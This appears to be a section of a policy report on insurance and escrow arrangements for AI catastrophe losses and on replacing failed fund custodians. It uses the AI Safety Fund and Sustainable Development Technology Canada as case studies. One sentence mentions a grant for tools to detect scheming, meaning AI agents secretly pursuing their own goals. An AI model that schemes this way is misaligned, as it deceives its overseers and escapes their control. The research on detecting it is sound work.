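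AI Frontiers suggests a combination in which a measurable event moves the money into escrow and a court later confirms who is liable. This would keep the money from going back to investors during the lawsuit, but it wouldn't pay victims any sooner. The terms could release a tenth of the money immediately for urgent needs, much as nuclear insurers advanced money after Three Mile Island.

### Pricing a loss that has no history

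Insurers normally set premiums from past claims, but AI has produced few claims that would help them price a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, so last year's claims involve much weaker systems. Underwriters may also lack access to the most dangerous models because developers restrict who can use them.

Trout replies that insurers price unfamiliar risks fairly well once they have noticed them. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet cyber insurers' claims that year came to only 32 percent of their premiums. Property insurers did much worse in the pandemic, because many hadn't realised that their policies might cover businesses closed by a lockdown. He therefore proposes that the AI insurer search systematically for new threats.

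That seems worth doing, but cyber insurers' record is weak evidence that anyone can price an AI catastrophe. They stayed profitable partly by excluding catastrophes, and Trout's mandate would forbid AI insurers to do the same.

Trout and colleagues suggest using performance tests as a substitute for past claims. A test has the advantage of measuring the current system. But a developer whose premium depends on the score will learn how to raise it, so the insurer would have to keep changing the test.

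The range of plausible prices is very wide. The expected annual cost of a $2 billion loss is $20 million if its chance is 1 in 100 each year, but $2 million if it is 1 in 1,000. Nobody has good evidence for choosing between these probabilities, and the prices insurers mentioned to Trout are far above both expected costs.

This uncertainty makes it easy for insurers to charge too little. Those entering a new market may undercut one another to win customers and collect data. A mutual with no competitors doesn't face that pressure, but its members set their own premiums and may prefer to spend the money on chips. Trout would accept only insurers with a strong financial rating from an agency such as AM Best. This would discourage obvious recklessness, but it wouldn't help if the agency underestimated the danger too. The members would pay for the mistake later through retrospective premiums, though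 the executives who chose the low price might have left by then.

### Correlated losses and harms beyond any fund

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers can't afford a mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so a flaw in one model could plausibly cause that many losses.

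The large membership of Afroze's sector pools wouldn't solve the problem, because a flaw in one model would hit every member that uses it. If 1,000 hospitals joined the health pool and divided equally among three models, a flaw in one model would hit about 333 hospitals at once. The pool would spread that risk no better than a pool of three members.

A developers' mutual has the same weakness. By the formula for mutuals given earlier, pooling five members with independent losses would cut the typical swing in the average loss to 45 percent of one member's. If the correlation between their losses were 0.5, pooling would cut it only to 77 percent. The mutual would do little to smooth losses, and would be useful mainly because several rich companies would back each claim and each would have a reason to monitor the others.

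Its supporters reply that the state can cover the losses that the industry can't. CSIS points out that the nuclear scheme is an imperfect guide to how to do this. A reactor accident happens in one known place under one regulator, but a faulty model could cause 50,000 small losses in different industries over several months, and somebody would have to decide whether they counted as one event.

Views also differ on when to authorise a backstop. CSIS thinks doing so before the data exists would have unpredictable results. Trout and colleagues point to the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which insurers withdrew terrorism cover and some flights and building projects stopped because their owners couldn't meet the terms of their loans. Congress could pass the definitions and the certification procedure now and decide the size of the federal layer later. That would settle the most contentious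 legal questions before anyone had a claim.

Some harms are too large for any of these arrangements. Direct damage of $100 billion would be ten times the size of the five-member fund. Trout and colleagues estimate that health-related losses from COVID-19 exceeded $10 trillion in the United States alone. Some experts fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction, for which no fund could compensate anyone. Insurance against the worst cases is useful only if the insurer's inspections and prices make them less likely.

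### Rivals as inspectors

A small mutual gives its members a stronger reason to inspect one another. In the earlier example of a skipped safety measure, each of 20 members bore $0.5 million of the extra losses, so none would pay for a $1 million inspection alone. In a mutual of five, each bears $2 million. The careless company's share cancels out what it saves by skipping the measure, and any of the other four would save money by paying for the inspection alone.

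But frontier developers compete fiercely, and an inspector might see a rival's unreleased model or a weakness in its security. American nuclear utilities had less to fear, because most of them sold power in separate regions when they set up their mutual. Trout suggests that developers could occasionally lend the mutual engineers, whose expertise it badly needs. But an OpenAI engineer who spent six months examining Anthropic's next model would still know what she had seen when she returned to OpenAI. It would be safer for the mutual's permanent staff to do the inspections, and for the other members to see only the resulting rating and surcharge.

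The members might also work together to shut out competitors. Afroze asks for partial immunity from antitrust law so that competitors can agree on premiums and safety standards, but that protection needs limits. If the law requires insurance and five established companies own the only insurer, they can keep a sixth out of business by refusing to cover it or by quoting a price it can't afford. The law could let a rejected company appeal to a regulator and require the mutual to charge every member by the same published formula.

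### Whether insurers reduce risk at all

According to CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurance had largely failed to improve security. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked for few precautions and enforced them inconsistently. They may even have helped to finance the criminals by reimbursing ransoms. If insurers usually behave this way, a large AI fund would pay some victims but prevent little harm.

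A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI replies that insurance can reduce harm when the people it covers already had too little reason to be careful. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but gains nothing from their added safety. An insurer that covers the whole street gains from every fire it prevents, so it has more reason than any one homeowner to pay for fireproofing. Safety research may be similar, because one developer's discovery can help all the others.

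Trout also cites studies of pollution insurance. Insurance sometimes seems to have made companies less careful about frequent, minor pollution, but it seems to have made them more careful about catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills or leaks from storage tanks. This supports his preference for covering only catastrophes. But storage tanks leak often enough for insurers to learn which precautions work, and nobody wants AI catastrophes to happen often enough for insurers to learn the same way.

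CSIS accepts much of the criticism of cyber insurance and blames its failings on insurers' inability to see what their customers were doing. It recommends an incident database and licensed private verifiers. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of these verifiers, sponsored the research. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, much as banks shopped around for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AI Frontiers would tie the price of its bond to a safety index, which it compares to a credit rating, so it could face the same problem.

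CSIS replies that the verifiers would need a public licence, and that the bills in Connecticut and Ohio bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules help, but a developer could still choose the most lenient licensed verifier. It would be better for the insurer to choose and pay the verifier, as the Global Fund does with its local agents, because the insurer loses money if the verifier misses something. In a mutual, the developers under inspection also own the insurer, so directors who don't work for any of them should choose the verifier.

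## Replacing a custodian that fails or closes

A charity that holds a safety fund usually can't call on members for more money when it runs short, as an insurance mutual can. If the charity goes broke or its directors misbehave, someone else has to take over the fund. When the terms name no successor, the fund tends to go to whoever is nearest and best organised, often the funder.

The terms of a custodian's appointment should specify which events end it, who decides that one of them has happened, who takes over, what happens to the records and unfinished grants, and where any leftover money goes. Choosing who decides that the custodian has failed is the most delicate of these, because a funder with sole authority can dismiss a custodian over an unwelcome finding, and a dishonest board with sole authority will stay.

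The law only partly settles what happens when a custodian fails or closes. A court can appoint a new trustee, and an American charity that dissolves must generally leave its remaining assets to charitable purposes, but that category is very broad. Few charities settle the rest themselves. Many never consider in their planning what a closure would look like, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why One Charity Chose to Wind Down While Still Flush With Cash*.

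### The AI Safety Fund under Meridian

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association they had founded. The companies and four philanthropic donors (the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn) committed more than $10 million, mainly for new ways of testing the most capable AI models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* didn't break the sum down by donor. OpenAI's nonprofit gave $1 million in 2024, according to the Observer.

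The Meridian Institute, an American nonprofit consultancy, administered the fund for the companies, with help from an advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience. The institute was never fully separate from the companies. In *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), it called the Forum its partner and said it planned to draw on the member companies' expertise.

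Meridian began the first round in April 2024 with researchers it had approached itself. Among other work, the fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that measure how well an AI model can help with practical problems in virus research. The research group SecureBio finished the test in early 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*.

Meridian invited open applications for the next round. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity, published in November, set out planned grants of $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year. Applicants had to meet a conflict-of-interest policy. The call described the fund as "independent of its funders" and stated that critical views of them wouldn't rule out a proposal. A December call on AI agents repeated these assurances. The deadlines were 20 and 31 January 2025, respectively.

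On 12 May (June, according to the Forum), before the fund had announced any winners, Meridian Institute (2025) said that it was closing. It had less work lined up, and its chair blamed recent policy shifts on top of "an already-challenging financial picture". Meridian would lay off most of its staff, put its general counsel in charge and try to finish winding down by the end of September. It was still looking for money to pay for the transition.

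Meridian said it would transfer projects to other institutions "where possible", but some projects had no new host. The Lacuna Fund, which Meridian also ran, could only ask its community to "stay tuned for updates".

### The funders' association takes over

The AI Safety Fund went to the Frontier Model Forum. A surviving copy of the fund's transition notice cites the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to match research spending to new safety priorities. These are real advantages. The Forum already knew the fund, and its members know which tests they lack. It might also have been difficult to find an independent body to take on a fund of this size within a few months. But the companies had avoided this closeness to developers by appointing Meridian.

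The Frontier Model Forum announced the results on 11 December 2025, more than ten months after the application deadlines. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, had received more than $5 million, an average of roughly $455,000 each. Meridian's closure can't explain the whole delay, because Meridian had the applications for more than three months before it announced the closure. Some recipients may also have received their money well before December.

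The pool and its purpose survived, but the outside administrator is gone. On its page about the fund, the Forum used to describe it as "administered independently" and now says that it manages the fund directly. It is unclear whether the Forum kept the other safeguards. The December announcement refers to "a rigorous review process" but doesn't mention the advisory committee, the conflict-of-interest policy or the promise to critics.

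There is no public evidence that the Forum has rejected a proposal because it might embarrass a member. It isn't clear who chose the 11 winners, since Meridian's reviewers may have done much of the selection before they left. Some grants could produce awkward results for developers. One went to Apollo Research for tools to detect scheming, which is when AI agents secretly pursue their own goals.

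Outsiders would find it hard to spot bias. About nine in ten proposals failed, so rejecting a critical one would be weak evidence of bias. They would need to see the rejected proposals and the reviewers' scores, and compare the two administrators' decisions.

The next grants may be more informative, because the Frontier Model Forum will choose them from the start. It plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks", and will presumably decide which bottlenecks are urgent. The announcement didn't include the amount left. In August 2026 the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page still listed only two rounds of grants, and its latest news was from December.

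Meridian made the promise to critics in its calls for proposals, so the promise depended on Meridian. If the funders had written it into the terms of the pool, any successor would have had to keep it.

### Sustainable Development Technology Canada

Misconduct is harder to deal with than closure, because the custodian may want to stay. Sustainable Development Technology Canada (SDTC) gave grants to companies developing clean technology, so it wasn't a safety fund, but its removal is unusually well documented. It was one of the Canadian foundations that had worried Sheila Fraser in 2002. The federal government had committed $2.1 billion to it since 2001. (All the sums in this case are in Canadian dollars.)

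Its board looked independent on paper. The government appointed seven of the 15 directors, including the chair. A separate council of 15 members, drawn from people and organisations in the field, appointed the other eight.

In January 2023 the board received whistleblowers' allegations of financial mismanagement and poor treatment of staff. A board committee hired the law firm of the foundation's own outside counsel to investigate the allegations. In February the allegations reached ISED, the government department that funded the foundation. Consultants hired by ISED reported weaknesses in how the foundation was run that September, and the minister suspended funding in October.

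The Auditor General of Canada's *Report 6—Sustainable Development Technology Canada* (2024) covers March 2017 to December 2023. Auditors examined 58 projects and judged 10 ineligible. Some of the 10 didn't develop or demonstrate a new technology, and others claimed unreasonable environmental benefits. The foundation had approved $59 million for these projects and paid out $51 million.

Six of the 16 projects the whistleblowers named were ineligible, compared with four of 42 in a representative sample. The auditors estimated from that sample that about 16 of the projects they hadn't examined were also ineligible.

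They also found 90 cases, connected to nearly $76 million of funding, in which the foundation's records showed that people hadn't followed its conflict-of-interest policies. In 25 of these, directors took part in decisions about companies after declaring a conflict. Another 63 came from two votes that gave pandemic relief to every company in the portfolio. The other two involved an outside reviewer. In 96 other cases, directors declared a conflict and stepped aside properly.

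The foundation had a partial defence. The law required its board to include people from the clean technology industry, so conflicts were bound to arise. Directors said lawyers had told them they could vote on the pandemic payments. The foundation also argued that its list of conflicts was out of date and that a current one would have removed at least 41 of the 90 cases, which would still leave up to 49. The auditors couldn't tell whether the decisions would have been different if the directors had stepped aside. In ISED's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on the Public Accounts* (2024), the department said that neither the audit nor the consultants had found evidence of fraud.

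### Moving the programme and recovering the money

On 4 June 2024, the day the audit came out, the government appointed a new board of three former senior public servants and announced that the National Research Council, a federal agency, would take over the programme. The temporary board could restart funding under stricter terms while it prepared the handover. The plan covered project files, data and continuing grants, and offered jobs at the council to staff below executive level. The three directors eventually completed the foundation's legal dissolution and resigned, according to Research Money's *Trouble-plagued Sustainable Development Technology Corporation is now officially history*.

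The government could have kept the foundation and given it a better board, but it argued that the arm's-length model was itself at fault and that a state agency is subject to much stricter oversight. The government was probably right about oversight, but ISED had also failed to use the powers it already had. It did not audit the foundation's compliance at any time in the nearly seven years the auditors examined.

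The handover was slow for the companies. Funding resumed for existing projects, but entrepreneurs and investors told BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, that they weren't sure anyone was processing new grants (BetaKit's *SDTC funding flowing again*). The council opened the new programme to applications in the summer of 2025. Osman (2026) puts the pause in normal operations at nearly two years (*Ottawa’s tarnished greentech program is back*).

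The new programme has $150 million over three years, a third as much per year as the $750 million over five years that the government had earlier planned to give the foundation. By May 2026 the council had signed 88 agreements and had only $18 million left for new projects until 2028–29. The chair of an industry group called the programme "greatly diminished", though he would be expected to complain because his members want grants. The move to a state agency didn't require the smaller budget, which was a political choice. But a scandal makes it easier to cut a programme, and deserving applicants lose out as well.

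The recovery of the money is much less clear. The foundation had decided that 12 recipients of cancelled projects owed $6.2 million because they couldn't show they had spent it on eligible costs. ISED was entitled to recover that sum from the foundation whether or not the recipients repaid it, but it did not start asking for information about cancelled projects until December 2023.

The ineligible projects were harder to deal with. In June 2024 the foundation told a parliamentary committee that an outside reviewer would reassess its projects, and that if any were found ineligible, "recovery would be considered" (openparliament.ca (2024)). In another hearing, a member of Parliament said the foundation couldn't cancel a contract if the mistake was its own (openparliament.ca). Marta Morgan, one of the new directors, replied that the board would review each project before resuming its funding.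 It isn't clear how much, if anything, the government recovered from ineligible projects.

### How the two cases compare

| | AI Safety Fund | Sustainable Development Technology Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Why the custodian went | It ran out of money | The government removed it after an audit |
| Who took over | The corporate funders' industry association | An agency of the government that had funded it |
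| Delay for applicants | More than ten months from the deadlines to the announcement | Nearly two years without normal operations |
| What happened to the money | The Forum kept it for the same purpose | A smaller programme replaced the foundation |

Meridian closed for its own reasons, and no one seems to have accused it of running the AI Safety Fund badly. The Canadian foundation still had money and staff but lost the government's trust. Yet in both cases control of the pool moved closer to its funders. That may have been reasonable in Canada, where an elected government had provided public money. It is more worrying when the funders are companies and the pool funds research on their products.

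### Signs that were visible earlier

Meridian's chair said its finances had been difficult before the policy shifts of 2025. American charities publish tax returns, but often a year or more late, so a funder should ask its custodian for quarterly figures on cash and signed contracts. A charity with four months of running costs in the bank can still arrange a decent handover. When Meridian announced its closure, it was "out of runway" and asking for help to pay for its handover.

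In Canada, the clearest early sign of trouble was the decline in the foundation's council from 14 members in March 2017 to two by 2020. The board had supported leaving the seats empty, and anyone with a list of the members could have noticed the decline. The two remaining members, one of whom was the foundation's outside lawyer, went on to appoint five directors, although the foundation's rules required at least five members for a decision.

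ISED's 2023 *Sustainable Development Technology Canada (SDTC) fact-finding exercise report*, written by consultants, found that every funding decision it reviewed was a unanimous approval, with no sign of disagreement. Unanimity alone is weak evidence of a problem, because staff had already rejected more than half of the detailed proposals before the directors saw them. But the directors were also voting on companies in which some of them had an interest, so the unanimous votes deserved a closer look.

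A senior ISED official regularly attended board meetings as a non-voting observer. The directors took his silence to mean that the department agreed with them, while he thought he was there to provide information about government policy. An observer like this can be worse than none, because everyone assumes that somebody else is checking. If a funder sends an observer, the terms should require the observer to report problems in writing and should state that silence doesn't mean consent.

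### A succession clause in plain words

The following terms would suit a pool of about $30 million for AI safety research. The numbers are illustrative.

1. **Early warning.** The custodian tells the funder and the enforcer within ten days if its own cash falls below nine months of running costs, if its audited accounts are late, or if its board or council has too few people to make a valid decision.
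2. **Automatic replacement.** The custodian's appointment ends if it becomes insolvent, decides to close, or doesn't fix one of these problems within 90 days.
3. **Removal for misconduct.** The funder, the enforcer, a grantee or a member of staff can complain to an arbitrator named in the terms. The arbitrator rules within 60 days, and only the arbitrator or a court can remove the custodian. Disagreement with its findings is never a ground.
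4. **Temporary control.** While the arbitrator considers a serious complaint, an outside administrator makes the payments already due but awards no new grants.
5. **Successor.** The terms name a first and a second choice, and both confirm every year that they are still willing. A funder, or a body that funders control, can take over only if nobody else will, only for six months, and only with the enforcer's approval.
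6. **Rules that stay with the pool.** The successor must keep the same rules on conflicts of interest, publication and critics of the funders.
7. **Records.** Every three months the custodian gives an outside body an up-to-date copy of its grant agreements, payment dates, reviewers' scores and declared conflicts.
8. **Grants and applications.** Existing grants continue on the same terms. The successor makes any late payment within 30 days and decides on waiting applications within 90.
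9. **Mistaken grants.** A recipient that lied pays the money back. One that applied honestly keeps what it has already spent, and the successor decides whether to pay the rest.
10. **Leftover money.** It goes to the successor for the same purpose and never back to the funder. If neither choice can serve, a court picks someone else.

A custodian that is short of cash can't pay for its own replacement, so the pool should include a small reserve for this. Keeping four people for six months at $15,000 a month each would cost $360,000, or 1.2 percent of the pool. The outside administrator should control the reserve, because a struggling custodian will be tempted to spend it on staying open.

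The restriction on funders is the term they are most likely to resist, and it may be impractical for a small fund. Few organisations understand AI safety research, have the staff to run a grant programme and take no money from AI companies. A funder could pay the two named successors a modest annual fee to stay ready, or let an established university or research council serve as the second choice. Either option would probably be slower than handing the pool to the industry's association, as the companies did in 2025.

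Spending the rest of a pool sometimes serves its purpose better than replacing the custodian. In August 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants worth almost $35 million since 2017, announced that they were closing it and would spend what was left. As *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* explains, the fund's identity was closely tied to the people who ran it, so the new team preferred to start under a new name. Closing a fund this way makes sense when donors gave because they trusted particular people's judgement. A succession clause could let a custodian that closes voluntarily, with its accounts in order, spend the rest of the pool within a year. A custodian under investigation shouldn't have that option.
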